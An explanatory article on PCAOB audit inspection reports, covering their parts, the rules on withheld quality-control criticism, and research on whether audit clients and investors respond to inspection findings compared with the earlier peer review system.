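# Whether PCAOB inspection reports inform audit clients and investors

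## What an inspection report publishes, withholds and measures

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that oversees the audits of companies listed in the United States. Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its staff inspect the accounting firms that audit listed companies, and it publishes a report on each inspection. Before that, audit firms reviewed one another in a system called peer review. Researchers, regulators and the audit profession disagree on whether the reports give companies and investors information that they use. They disagree partly because the reports cover a selection of audits, name no clients and usually appear without the findings on the firm's quality control.

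### Why audit quality is hard to see

A listed company prepares its own annual accounts, and an outside audit firm tests them and gives an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules. For many companies, the firm also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the company's own checks against error and fraud in its accounts. The company, which US rules call an issuer, is the audit firm's client and pays for the work. The audit committee of the company's board hires and oversees the firm and can dismiss it.

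More than 1,600 firms worldwide have registered with the PCAOB, according to its *Investor Bulletin* (2025). But George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, estimates in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the value of the listed market.

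Investors see the auditor's opinion but almost none of the work behind it. The opinion uses standard wording and is nearly always favourable. If a client's accounts are correct, a careful audit and a careless one lead to the same opinion, and the difference is visible only in work papers that the audit firm does not publish. Poor work may be discovered only when the accounts are found to be wrong, which can take years or never happen.

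The audit committee is closer to the audit because it meets the people doing it, but it does not repeat their tests and, unlike PCAOB inspectors, does not review their work papers. It has to judge the audit by other signs. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* summarizes their answers. The chairs valued open communication, continuity in the audit team and access to technical specialists, and they asked their own management what it thought of the auditors. They also used inspection reports, mainly to follow a firm's deficiencies over time and to compare it with its peers.

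### From selection to publication

How often the PCAOB inspects a firm depends on how many issuers the firm audits. Section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7214*) requires annual inspections of firms that regularly audit more than 100 issuers and inspections at least every three years for the rest. Rule 4003, in the PCAOB's *Section 4. Inspections*, counts the issuers a firm reported on in the previous calendar year. A firm with exactly 100 is therefore in the three-year group, although Kramer's post puts the threshold for annual inspection at "100 or more". He also counts six annually inspected firms: the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton. The group must be wider, because the PCAOB's *Firm Inspection Reports* page offers separate data on annually inspected firms outside the global networks. In 2024 the PCAOB (2025) inspected 171 firms with listed clients and reviewed portions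 of more than 800 audits.

Inspectors generally review a firm's most recently completed audits, and the firm has no influence on which ones they choose. They pick most of them because they see a heightened risk that the accounts are materially wrong. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, they weigh economic trends, industry developments, the client's market value and changes in it, the partner in charge and earlier inspection results. They pick others at random, so that any audit may be reviewed. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits by a large firm, of which inspectors chose 48 by risk and 12 at random. A "target team", which studies particular topics across firms, chose the remaining four. One of its topics that year was audit work sent to offshore service centres.

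Inspectors review only selected areas of each audit, usually complex ones or ones where they have found faults before. At Deloitte they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits, inventory in 22 and business combinations in nine.

According to the PCAOB's description of its 2026 procedures, inspectors read the work papers for the chosen areas and interview the audit team. When a test seems missing or too weak, they discuss it with the firm and may look at further documents. If they still see a problem, they describe it in a written comment form, and the firm may answer in writing. The PCAOB then evaluates whether the matter belongs in the report. Inspectors have no direct access to the client's management or books. They have only the auditor's records and what the client has published, so they often cannot tell whether a badly tested figure is also wrong.

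Rule 4007 gives the firm at least 30 days to respond to a draft report. The Board, the PCAOB's governing body, can then adopt the draft, revise it or have the inspectors do more work. Firms can contest findings at this stage, and how far they succeed is now disputed. The Board sends the final report to the firm, to state regulators and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator that supervises the PCAOB. A firm that responded to the draft and still disagrees has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review.

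Inspection reports appear long after the audits they cover. Deloitte's 2025 inspection covered audits of accounts for years generally ending in 2024. The final report is dated May 21, 2026, and the PCAOB published the six largest firms' reports together on August 13, according to its notice of that date. For a client whose financial year ended on December 31, 2024, that is more than 19 months after the year-end. By then, the client would normally have published its 2025 accounts with a new audit opinion. The lag varies. The previous cycle's Big Four reports were dated February 26, 2025, and came out on March 31. Reports on smaller firms can take longer. The PCAOB's report on its 2024 inspection of PricewaterhouseCoopers in Singapore is dated June 11, 2026, three weeks after the Deloitte report.

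### The parts of a report

The PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* recounts that the board decided in its early days to put only the most serious kinds of deficiency in the public portion of a report. The board introduced the present layout in June 2020, in the first substantial change since the reports began (PCAOB, 2020). According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB releases inspection reports for six largest firms in new format*, the redesign added a classification of deficient audits, three years of data for annually inspected firms and a section on lesser breaches of the rules.

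**Part I.A** lists the audits in which the firm issued its opinion without sufficient evidence to support it. Deloitte had three. In the audit of a consumer staples company, it tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that certain business units used to record revenue. It then relied on controls when it set the size of a sample, and the sample was too small. In the audit of a materials company, it identified revenue as a fraud risk but tested customer discounts against a client-produced report that it had not checked. In the audit of a financial company, it tested automated controls that depended on contracts' effective dates, but tested no controls over the accuracy of those dates.

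The PCAOB sorts such audits into three classes: those with a single deficiency, those with several, and those with an incorrect opinion. An audit is in the third class if the inspection led the client to restate its accounts (correct those already published) or led the firm to withdraw or revise its opinion on internal control. None of the three Deloitte audits was in this class. In the other two classes, a Part I.A finding concerns missing evidence, and the accounts may be correct. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, counts one restatement from 312 audits reviewed in 2025.

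The deficiency rate is the number of audits listed in Part I.A divided by the number inspected. For Deloitte, it was 3 out of 64, or just under 5 percent. PCAOB staff saw continued improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), though the reasons are disputed. The rate covers only the audits the PCAOB selected, and only the parts of them it chose to review. The PCAOB says that its selection does not represent a firm's work as a whole and that a report is not meant as a "balanced report card".

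The report does not name any clients. In Part I.A the PCAOB identifies each client by a letter and an industry sector ("Issuer A – Consumer Staples"), and omits the sector where it could reveal the client's identity. It does not list the 61 audits without Part I.A findings. Section 104 requires the PCAOB to publish its findings only "in appropriate detail" and subject to confidentiality, and the cover of the Deloitte report cites sections 104(g)(2) and 105(b)(5)(A) as the grounds for its omissions. A shareholder in a food company that Deloitte audits therefore cannot learn from the report whether Issuer A is that company, or whether inspectors looked at its audit.

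Part I.B covers breaches of standards that did not leave the audit opinion unsupported. It is public, but it gives only counts, without the letters that stand in for clients' names or the clients' sectors. In one of 61 audits, Deloitte had not asked the audit committee about fraud risks. In three of 61, it had not told the committee certain things about how it evaluated the client's dealings with related parties.

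**Part I.C**, which is also public and also omits names, covers independence, the rules that keep an auditor from having a stake in its client. Inspectors found ten instances, across eight clients, of services that the audit committee had not approved in advance. Deloitte reported another 110 possible breaches across 67 clients, and 34 of the possible breaches were investments in companies it audited. The PCAOB had not evaluated the reasons for them and cautions against comparing totals between firms, since a high number may reflect a large firm or a thorough search.

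**Part II** contains any criticism of the firm's quality control, the system by which it manages partners, accepts clients, supervises audits and monitors its own work. Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* that a new standard for such systems takes effect on December 15, 2026. In the public copy of the Deloitte report, Part II has only a heading and a general explanation of the procedure, so readers cannot tell whether the complete version contains criticism. They cannot work it out from Part I either, because the PCAOB tells them not to draw conclusions about quality control from the findings on individual audits.

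The firm's response appears in an appendix. The PCAOB omits the firm's comments on the nonpublic portions unless the firm asks it to publish them. It also routinely grants requests to withhold comments on draft statements that it later corrected or removed, so outsiders usually cannot see how the final report differs from the draft.

### How withheld criticism becomes public

Under section 104(g)(2), the PCAOB may not publish criticism of a firm's quality control if the firm addresses the criticism to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the date of the report. The firm submits evidence of its improvements, the director of inspections makes a recommendation and the Board decides. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process*, staff consider whether the firm chose steps suited to the particular problem and how far it carried them out, allowing for the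 firm's size and the complexity of its practice.

Under Rule 4009(d), if the firm submits nothing, the PCAOB publishes the criticism when the 12 months end. If the firm submits evidence and the Board finds it insufficient, the PCAOB waits until the deadline for appealing to the SEC has passed. If the firm appeals, the PCAOB waits until the SEC has finished its review, unless the SEC directs otherwise. The PCAOB then issues an expanded report, which is the original report with the unremedied portions of Part II added. It announced one expanded report in a notice of March 26, 2026 and two more in a notice of September 1, 2026. Any criticism in the Deloitte report could not appear before May 21, 2027, unless Deloitte disclosed it. Criticism published then would describe the system as inspectors found it in 2025.

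When Part II is not public, readers therefore cannot easily tell whether the inspectors found nothing, the firm fixed what they found, or the 12 months or an appeal is still running. An expanded report is much clearer because it contains the original criticism and shows that the firm failed to fix the problem within a year. The restriction applies to the PCAOB, but the firm may still show withheld findings to its clients' audit committees. The disclosure rules may also change. An advisory group has begun to discuss inspection reporting and remediation, according to the PCAOB's notice of August 24, 2026.

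### Four meanings of "inform"

People who argue over whether these reports inform anyone often have different questions in mind. One is whether firms with more findings do worse audits, which inspections might measure badly because the selection is weighted towards risk and covers only parts of each audit. Another is whether audit committees and investors read the reports, or hear of them from someone who has, while the findings still matter to them. A third is whether the reports change what people think of the audit firm, since even a careful reader may think no better or worse of it. The last is whether people act on the reports, such as by dismissing the firm, demanding more work from it or selling a client's shares.

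Readers act on an inspection report only if its findings reflect more than noise, they read it, they consider the findings serious, and they have a better firm to turn to. When researchers observe no reaction, any of these four conditions may have failed. Even if all four held, readers may not have reacted because they already knew about the findings. An audit committee that heard about a finding from its auditor a year earlier has no reason to act when the report is published.

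The interviews with audit committee chairs help show whether inspection reports reach the chairs and, to a degree, whether the reports influence what they believe. They are weak evidence that the chairs act on the reports. The PCAOB conducted the interviews, and people talking to a regulator have some reason to call its reports important.

### Two ways to look for a reaction

Most of the research looks for actions taken in response to a report, because actions leave a record. One test counts an audit firm's clients before and after a report. Suppose a firm with serious findings goes from 40 clients to 36, a loss of 10 percent. Some of those clients would have left anyway, through mergers, bankruptcy or delisting, so the researcher compares the firm with similar firms whose reports were clean. If those firms lost 4 percent over the same period, the remaining 6 percentage points are the estimated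 effect of the findings.

Such a difference does not show who ended the relationship. The client may have left because of the report, or the firm may have decided that auditing listed companies under inspection was no longer profitable. A result near zero is also ambiguous. Changing auditors is expensive and slow because the new firm has to learn the business, and a very large company has few firms to choose from. An audit committee that takes a finding seriously may keep the firm and ask for a different partner, which would not appear in a count of clients.

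The other test uses share prices. A share's abnormal return is its actual return minus the return to be expected from the movement of the market over the same days:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share usually moves 1.2 percent for each 1 percent move in the market, and the market rises by 1 percent on the day a report is published, the share's expected return is 1.2 percent. If the share instead falls by 0.3 percent, its abnormal return is −1.5 percent. Other news may have moved a single share on a single day, so researchers average abnormal returns over many clients and usually add them up over a few days around publication. An average clearly different from zero suggests that investors learned something that changed their view of the companies' value.

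The test needs a date when the news was new and a company to which it applied, and inspection reports make both hard to identify. Client anonymity obscures the result most. Deloitte's 67 clients with self-reported independence problems were about 3 percent of its audits, which implies roughly 2,200 audits in all. If investors would mark down each of the three clients in Part I.A by 5 percent on learning their names, but without names suspect all clients equally, the expected loss on any one client is 5 percent times 3/2,200, or less than a hundredth of one percent. Knowing the sector helps only a little. If one of the three clients and a tenth of all clients were in consumer staples, the expected loss for each client in that sector would be about 0.02 percent, far below the ordinary daily movement of a share.

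News about the whole firm, rather than about three of its audits, could in principle move the share prices of all its clients at once. But the PCAOB now posts the largest firms' reports on the same day, and their clients make up most of the market. If investors lost some confidence in all of these firms together, the market would fall along with the clients, and subtracting the market's return would remove most of the effect. Researchers can still measure a difference between the clients of firms with better and worse reports, or a reaction in the rarer cases where investors can connect a finding to a particular company.

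## The view that the reports tell clients little about audit firm quality

In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found no evidence that audit firms won clients after clean PCAOB inspection reports or lost them after bad ones during the first three years of reports. If clients had learned from the reports which firms do good work, they would have moved to the firms with clean ones. Clients had responded to the opinions published under the earlier peer review system, so Lennox and Pittman concluded that the public now knew less about differences between audit firms than before. They attributed this to the PCAOB leaving out an overall rating of each firm and withholding its findings on a firm's quality control unless the firm fails to fix the problems.

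The evidence that clients responded to peer review is fairly strong, but the evidence that they ignore PCAOB reports is weaker than the conclusion suggests, mainly because the sample is small and most of its audit firms are tiny.

### Clients gained and lost after a report

Lennox and Pittman studied the 545 reports that the PCAOB issued from 2005 to 2007. Of these, 250 disclosed no weakness (the paper's word for a published finding on an audit), 147 disclosed one and 148 disclosed more than one. For each report, they counted the clients that the audit firm gained and lost over the next 12 months, because companies usually appoint their auditor once a year.

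They counted only cases in which a client dismissed its auditor. Audit firms often resign to get rid of risky clients, so a resignation is little evidence of what the client thought of the firm. They also excluded mergers of audit firms and the clients that left Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as it collapsed. Including resignations did not change the main results.

Large firms gain and lose dozens of clients in a year, while most small firms gain and lose none. A simple count would mostly reflect a few large firms, so Lennox and Pittman used logarithms:

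net client change = ln(1 + clients gained) − ln(1 + clients lost)

The measure compares the number of clients a firm gains with the number it loses, and is not a percentage of the firm's clients. A firm that gains one client and loses none scores ln 2 − ln 1, or 0.69, and a firm that loses one and gains none scores −0.69. A firm that gains 50 and loses 60 scores about −0.18, whether it has 200 clients or 1,400.

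Audit firms with clean reports had an average net client change of 0.091, compared with 0.054 after reports with one weakness and −0.022 after reports with several. These differences are too small to rule out chance, although the averages fall in the order one would expect if clients used the reports. The largest difference, between clean reports and those with several weaknesses, is 0.113, with a t-statistic of 1.73. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. Researchers usually look for a value of about 2. The difference between clean reports and those with one weakness has a t-statistic of 0.75.

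Firms with several weaknesses were more likely than firms with clean reports to have a net loss of clients in the following year, but they were also more likely to have a net gain. About 11 percent of firms with clean reports had a net loss, compared with 34 percent of firms with several weaknesses, and 21 percent had a net gain, compared with 32 percent. Both differences arose because firms with several weaknesses tended to be larger, and a larger firm is more likely to win or lose at least one client in any year.

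### Why a count of findings misleads

Larger firms have more weaknesses in their inspection reports because inspectors look at more of their audits. The table gives averages from Lennox and Pittman by firm size. Its last column divides the average number of weaknesses by the average number of audits inspected.

| Clients of the audit firm | Reports | Audits inspected | Weaknesses reported | Weaknesses per audit inspected |
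|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2–3 | 127 | 2.3 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 4–10 | 137 | 3.4 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 11–99 | 102 | 5.9 | 1.78 | 0.30 |
| 100 or more | 22 | not published | 10.50 | unknown |

The number of weaknesses rises more than twentyfold from the smallest firms to the largest. Among firms with two to 99 clients, however, every size group has about 0.3 weaknesses per inspected audit. (Lennox and Pittman print much lower ratios for the larger of these groups, such as 0.08 for firms with 11 to 99 clients, but they seem to have swapped two columns. They print 0.31 as that group's ratio of weaknesses to clients, which cannot be higher than its ratio of weaknesses to inspected audits, because a firm cannot have fewer clients than inspected audits.) The PCAOB did not then publish how many audits it had inspected at the largest firms, but its fieldwork there lasted a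 median of five months, compared with four days at firms with fewer than 100 clients.

Suppose that two audit firms do work of the same quality. At either firm, inspectors find one weakness in 30 percent of the audits they open and none in the rest. The first firm has one client, so inspectors open one audit. They find 0.3 weaknesses on average, and the firm has a 70 percent chance of a clean report. The second firm has 27 clients, and inspectors open six audits. They find 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 weaknesses on average. The firm's chance of a clean report is 0.7⁶, or 12 percent, and its chance of two or more weaknesses is 58 percent. A company that compared the number of weaknesses in the two reports would usually think the second firm was worse. If inspectors opened 35 audits at a third firm of the same quality, they would find 10.5 weaknesses on average, which is the figure for the largest firms in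 the table.

A sensible audit committee would therefore pay little attention to the raw number. Dividing by the number of audits helps, but not much at the smallest firms, where the result depends on a single audit. Lennox and Pittman suggest that one reason for the higher figure of 0.48 is that inspectors may examine a firm's only audit more thoroughly than they would one of six.

### Tests that allow for size

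To deal with this, Lennox and Pittman used regressions to estimate how client changes vary with a report's content, holding other factors constant. They measured the content in three ways. The first was the logarithm of one plus the number of weaknesses. The second was the number of weaknesses divided by the number of audits inspected, which they could calculate only for firms with fewer than 100 clients. The third was the unexpected part of the first measure. They predicted that measure from the firm's size, any lawsuit against it, its previous peer review and the year, then subtracted the prediction from the actual value.

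The regressions controlled for the firm's client changes in the 12 months before the report, its number of clients, whether it had at least 100 clients, any pending lawsuit, the existence and content of an earlier peer review, and the year. Earlier client changes matter because firms that were already losing clients tended to keep losing them. The estimated effects on net client change were −0.054 for the count (t = −1.05), −0.030 for the ratio (t = −0.56) and −0.084 for the unexpected part (t = −1.54). Lennox and Pittman repeated the three tests using only whether a firm had a net gain, no change or a net loss. All six estimates are negative, as one would expect if clients avoided criticized firms, but none is statistically significant.

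They then looked for reasons why a real response might not have appeared:

- **Severity.** Clients might respond only to serious findings. Lennox and Pittman classified reports by whether the firm had missed an accounting error or given a wrong opinion, omitted a test, done an inadequate test, or failed to perform and document work, and by whether inspectors called the failures "pervasive". None of the five categories predicted client changes.
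- **Disputed findings.** Clients might believe an audit firm that publicly rejects the criticism. Leaving out the 86 reports in which firms disagreed with the findings made almost no difference.
- **Leaks.** The PCAOB typically issued its report about eight months after finishing the fieldwork, so clients might have heard the findings and acted before publication. Client changes around the end of the fieldwork were not related to the findings either.
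- **Firm size.** Newspapers covered the reports on large firms, so those firms' clients were more likely to have heard of them. Separate tests on firms with more and fewer than 100 clients found no significant effect. Nor did tests that split the sample at the median firm, which had three clients.

The last of these splits helps test whether anonymity explains the lack of response. An audit firm's only client knows that any audit finding is about its own accounts, and if a firm has two or three clients, each can make a good guess. If clients failed to respond only because they could not tell which audits the PCAOB had criticized, clients of the smallest firms should have responded. Lennox and Pittman found no such response, although they did not separately test the 157 reports on single-client firms.

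### How clients responded to peer review

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, required firms with listed clients to undergo a peer review every three years. The reviewers interviewed staff, checked a sample of work papers and gave one opinion on the whole firm. An unmodified opinion meant they had found no serious weaknesses. It was clean if it listed no weaknesses at all. It could also list "significant" weaknesses, which meant there was more than a remote possibility that the firm had breached auditing standards. A modified opinion meant serious weaknesses, and an adverse opinion meant very serious ones. The AICPA published the opinion, along with any weaknesses in quality control, as soon as the review was complete.

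Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, studied 1,001 of these reviews, issued between 1997 and 2003. In the following 12 months, the number of clients rose by an average of 3.5 percent at firms with clean opinions. It fell by 0.3 percent at firms with unmodified opinions that listed weaknesses, and by 6.8 percent at firms with modified or adverse opinions. Of the 41 firms in this last group, 12 had a net loss of clients and two had a net gain.

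To test whether clients left these firms because they already knew that the work was poor, Hilary and Lennox checked the 12 months before each opinion and found no significant relation between the opinion and client changes. They also sorted the weaknesses by whether clients could have noticed them unaided. A client can see that its accounts lack a required disclosure, for example, but not that its auditor keeps no list of companies in which staff may not invest. Only the weaknesses that clients could not have seen predicted client gains and losses. The sorting was subjective, but its results and the timing make it likely that clients learned something from the opinions.

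Lennox and Pittman extended this sample to 1,982 reviews through 2007 and used the same logarithmic measure as for PCAOB reports. The average net client change was 0.085 after a clean opinion, 0.039 after an unmodified opinion with weaknesses and −0.176 after a modified or adverse one. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.261, with a t-statistic of 4.28.

They then asked which parts of a peer review mattered. A modified or adverse opinion predicted a loss of clients even after they controlled for the number of weaknesses, so the rating itself seems to have had an effect. When they split the weaknesses by type, those in quality control had a statistically significant estimated effect of −0.089, while those in particular audits had an insignificant estimated effect of −0.042. PCAOB reports normally make only the audit-level weaknesses public. In a later summary of the paper, Lennox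 and Pittman say that the absence of ratings and quality control findings from the PCAOB's reports explains why clients do not find them informative.

The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. The estimate for audit-level weaknesses has a 95 percent interval of about −0.09 to 0.01, which includes the estimate for quality control, so the two kinds of weakness may have mattered equally. The evidence on ratings comes from only 64 modified or adverse opinions. The PCAOB has never published an overall rating, so nobody has observed how clients would respond to one.

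A change in the peer reviews also raises a doubt. From 2004, reviewers stopped examining audits of listed companies, because the PCAOB now inspected those. The peer review reports still contained an overall opinion and disclosed weaknesses in quality control, but clients responded to them much less. The estimated effect of a modified or adverse opinion shrank from −0.251 to −0.051, and the number of weaknesses no longer had a significant effect. Listed companies apparently wanted information about audits like their own and valued a rating of the firm much less without it.

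### Reviewers chosen by the firms

Clients responded to peer review opinions even though audit firms had some control over the opinions they received. In 914 of the 1,001 reviews in the earlier sample, another audit firm did the review, and the firm under review could choose which one. The AICPA prohibited two firms from reviewing each other, but Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers gave more favourable opinions to firms they did not compete with. Some clients may therefore have mistaken a friendly review for evidence of good work.

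Firms also tended to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion. In the 907 cases where Lennox and Pittman had consecutive reviews, 18 of the 26 firms with such an opinion changed reviewer (69 percent), compared with 283 of the 881 with other opinions (32 percent). There is only weak evidence that changing reviewers secured a better opinion. When PCAOB inspections began and some firms saw less need for peer review, those with unfavourable opinions were also more likely to leave the peer review programme.

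*From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a review of 47 studies, describes other loopholes in peer review. In one survey of audit firms, almost half admitted working on selected documents before the reviewers received them, and a fifth could choose which audit the reviewers would examine. The best-known failure came in December 2001, when Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean opinion shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents from its audit of Enron. Serious criticism was rare, with only about 3 percent of the 1,982 opinions modified or adverse.

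Under peer review, audit firms often picked their own reviewers, which created a conflict of interest. PCAOB inspection removes this conflict because the PCAOB chooses both the inspectors and the audits they inspect. However, its reports give clients the independent inspectors' findings without the clear rating that peer review provided. Companies left firms that received bad peer review opinions, which shows that they believed the opinions but does not show whether peer review or inspection is more accurate.

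Some separate evidence suggests that the peer review opinions were accurate. Hilary and Lennox found that firms with clean opinions were less likely to have had clients whose misleading accounts led to SEC enforcement, although the SEC may have used the opinions to decide where to look. The PCAOB also seems to have trusted the opinions when deciding which firms to inspect first. Of the previously peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12 percent had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3 percent of those inspected in 2005 and none of those inspected in 2006 or 2007.

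PCAOB inspectors also reported more weaknesses at firms with worse peer reviews, even after Lennox and Pittman controlled for firm size. Two separate groups of examiners tended to criticize the same firms, so the published findings must contain some information about quality, even if clients ignored them.

One possible reason is that clients doubted the inspectors' competence. Peer reviewers were practising auditors, whereas PCAOB inspectors had left practice. According to Löhlein, Mark DeFond is among the researchers who say the change from peer review to inspection gave up some expertise in return for independence. DeFond refereed Lennox and Pittman's paper and then discussed it in the same issue of the journal. In that discussion, *How should the auditors be audited?* (2010), he calls the subject one of the most important and controversial parts of the move to government regulation, and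 he examines what can and cannot be learned from their analysis.

The paper was already in press, so it contains no reply to him, but it does note that PCAOB inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public practice. Lennox and Pittman also found no significant response when they excluded the disputed reports, even though clients had least reason to doubt the inspectors when the audit firm had not objected. But an audit firm may keep its objections out of the published reply and still tell its clients that a finding is only a difference of opinion. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites interviews in which auditors described adverse findings this way.

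### What the null result cannot exclude

The difference of 0.113 between firms with clean reports and firms with several weaknesses is an estimate, and its margin of error is wide. Dividing it by its t-statistic gives the standard error:

0.113 / 1.73 = 0.065

Two standard errors on either side give a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.24. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, or a very slight one in the wrong direction, but equally with a large one. A firm that gains one client and loses none scores 0.69, so a difference of 0.24 would arise if about one in three firms with a clean report gained a client because of it and no firm with several weaknesses did. For audit firms with a median of three clients, that would be a strong incentive to do better work.

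The peer review gap of 0.261 lies just above this interval, but it may not show that clients cared more about peer review, because the groups are not equivalent. Modified and adverse opinions went to the worst 3 percent of firms, while 27 percent of PCAOB reports had several weaknesses. A milder comparison within peer review, between clean opinions and unmodified opinions with weaknesses, gives a gap of 0.046, less than half the PCAOB gap. This smaller gap is still just significant, with a t-statistic of 1.97, because it comes from 1,918 opinions and has a standard error of only 0.023.

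In the regressions, the estimated effect of the number of weaknesses is −0.054 for PCAOB reports and −0.092 for peer reviews under the old format. The 95 percent interval for the PCAOB estimate runs from about −0.16 to 0.05, which includes the peer review estimate. Lennox and Pittman found a clear response to peer reviews and no clear response to PCAOB reports, but they did not test whether the two responses differ. A rough test from their published figures, treating the estimates as independent, gives a t-statistic of about 0.7. On this measure, clients may have responded as strongly to PCAOB findings as to peer reviews.

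Only ten of the 545 reports in Lennox and Pittman's study concern the Big Four, which audit most of the market by value, and each report counts equally in the averages. The results therefore describe very small audit firms much better than large ones. Lennox and Pittman tested the firms with at least 100 clients separately, but those firms had only 22 reports in total, too few to detect any but a very large effect. The study offers almost no evidence on whether the reports would help a multinational choose between Deloitte and KPMG.

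The reports have changed since 2007. According to Löhlein, the PCAOB has added statistical information to all its reports since 2010, and readers can now see that Deloitte had three deficient audits out of 64. Lennox and Pittman had recommended adding the number of audits inspected, the weaknesses in quality control and an overall evaluation of the firm. The PCAOB has added only the first. Lennox and Pittman's explanation for the null result could therefore still apply to today's reports, although the problem of raw counts is much smaller.

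Löhlein also suggests that the three-year inspection cycle might explain the result, because a two-year-old report is a poor guide to a firm's present work. But clients responded to peer review, which had the same three-year cycle, so the cycle cannot explain a difference between the two systems.

Later research is divided. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites Lennox and Pittman and a 2015 study by Johnson, Keune and Winchel as finding little evidence that American clients change auditors after adverse reports. Löhlein, however, treats Lennox and Pittman as the exception in research up to 2016 and cites studies that found clients did dismiss their auditors, including after GAAP-deficient reports.

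All these tests assume that clients want a good audit. Lennox and Pittman defend the assumption with earlier research showing that companies with reputable auditors can raise money more cheaply and that audit firms lose business when their reputations suffer. They also removed 484 dismissals in which the company had disclosed something suspicious, such as illegal acts, a dispute over accounting or an SEC investigation, and got the same result. But companies that wanted an undemanding auditor and had disclosed nothing suspicious could remain in the sample. If a critical report led some clients to leave a firm and others to join it, the net change would be close to zero even though both groups had read the report. Still, the assumption was accurate enough for the same method to detect a response to peer review.

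Some clients may dismiss an audit firm after a bad report because its audits have improved. A firm that fixes its problems does more testing, charges higher fees and is more likely to find fault with a client's internal control. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites evidence that higher fees and adverse opinions on internal control increase the risk of dismissal. Studies that find dismissals after bad reports therefore don't necessarily show that clients wanted better audits.

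## The view that clients of small audit firms act on serious findings

Other researchers argue that clients do respond to inspection reports, and that the response is easiest to find at small audit firms. Clients of a Big Four firm already know roughly what standard of work to expect from its reputation, so an inspection report changes little, and a multinational that dislikes the report has few other firms to turn to. A company whose auditor has five listed clients can't rely on a well-known name, but it can choose among many similar firms. On this view, such a company will use the report, at least when the findings are serious.

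There is fairly good evidence that clients leave small audit firms after serious findings. It is less clear whether the published report prompts them to leave, and whether they leave because they want a better audit.

### Dismissals after the gravest reports

Abbott, Gunny and Zhang (2013), in *When the PCAOB talks, who listens?*, sorted reports into three classes of increasing severity. A clean report lists no deficient audits. In a GAAS-deficient report, the PCAOB finds only that audit work fell short of generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS). In a GAAP-deficient report, it finds that the auditor missed a departure from generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) in a client's accounts. For example, if an auditor accepts a client's inventory figure without testing it, that is a GAAS deficiency. If the client has also valued the inventory above what the accounting rules allow and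 the auditor misses this, it is a GAAP deficiency.

Abbott, Gunny and Zhang studied the smaller audit firms that the PCAOB inspects on a three-year cycle. Clients were more likely to dismiss a firm whose inspection report cited GAAP deficiencies, and they tended to replace it with another firm on that cycle that had no such report.

The three researchers explain this as a signal to investors. A company cannot show directly that its audit is good, but it can show that it wants a good one by dismissing a discredited auditor. In an earlier conference version of the paper, they argued that inspection reports suit this purpose because they are objective, specific, easy to find and vary from firm to firm.

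If this explanation is right, the companies with the most reason to reassure investors should respond most strongly, and they did. Dismissals rose more at companies with greater agency conflicts (a wider gap between what managers and shareholders want), an outside blockholder (a large investor who does not run the company), or an independent and expert audit committee.

Abbott and colleagues also checked whether clients used a bad report to get favours from a weakened auditor. They found no evidence that clients obtained lower fees in the following year or more lenient treatment on going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive.

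They conclude that the reports created differences in reputation among small firms that earlier research had grouped together as "other auditors". That claim is slightly overstated, since clients had already responded to differences between small firms' peer reviews. But it fits other evidence that the severity of findings matters. NACD, an association of company directors, cites a study in which clients were no more likely to dismiss triennially inspected firms with purely procedural deficiencies than firms with clean reports.

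### The smallest firms and the smaller clients

Brian Daugherty of the University of Wisconsin, who studied small firms' client losses with Dickins and Tervo, described their initial results to Compliance Week. Firms with deficient reports were more likely to lose listed clients, through dismissal or resignation, and some stopped auditing listed companies. The smallest firms, which typically had one listed client, lost clients at the highest rate. Most of the clients went to small firms that had a clean report or no report yet. A few chose a larger firm, and only 12 percent of those leaving a firm with a deficient report went to another such firm.

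Whether 12 percent is low depends on how many of the available firms had deficient reports. Of Lennox and Pittman's 545 reports, 295 (54 percent) disclosed at least one weakness. If every available firm had a report and clients chose at random, roughly 54 percent of clients would have gone to a firm with a deficient report. Including firms without reports lowers that figure, but it would fall to 12 percent only if about 78 percent of the available firms had no report. That is plausible for the first year or two of inspections but unlikely afterwards, so clients probably did avoid firms with deficient reports.

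Inspection reports do not name the clients whose audits the PCAOB inspected. In his doctoral dissertation, *Client Responses to Non-Compliant Audits*, Swanquist (2014) got around this by studying audit firms whose every client had been inspected, such as those with only one client. Using reports from 2005 to 2012, he found that when he could link a finding to a particular audit, clients dismissed deficient auditors at nearly twice the rate of the others. This largely fills a gap left by Lennox and Pittman, who did not test single-client firms separately.

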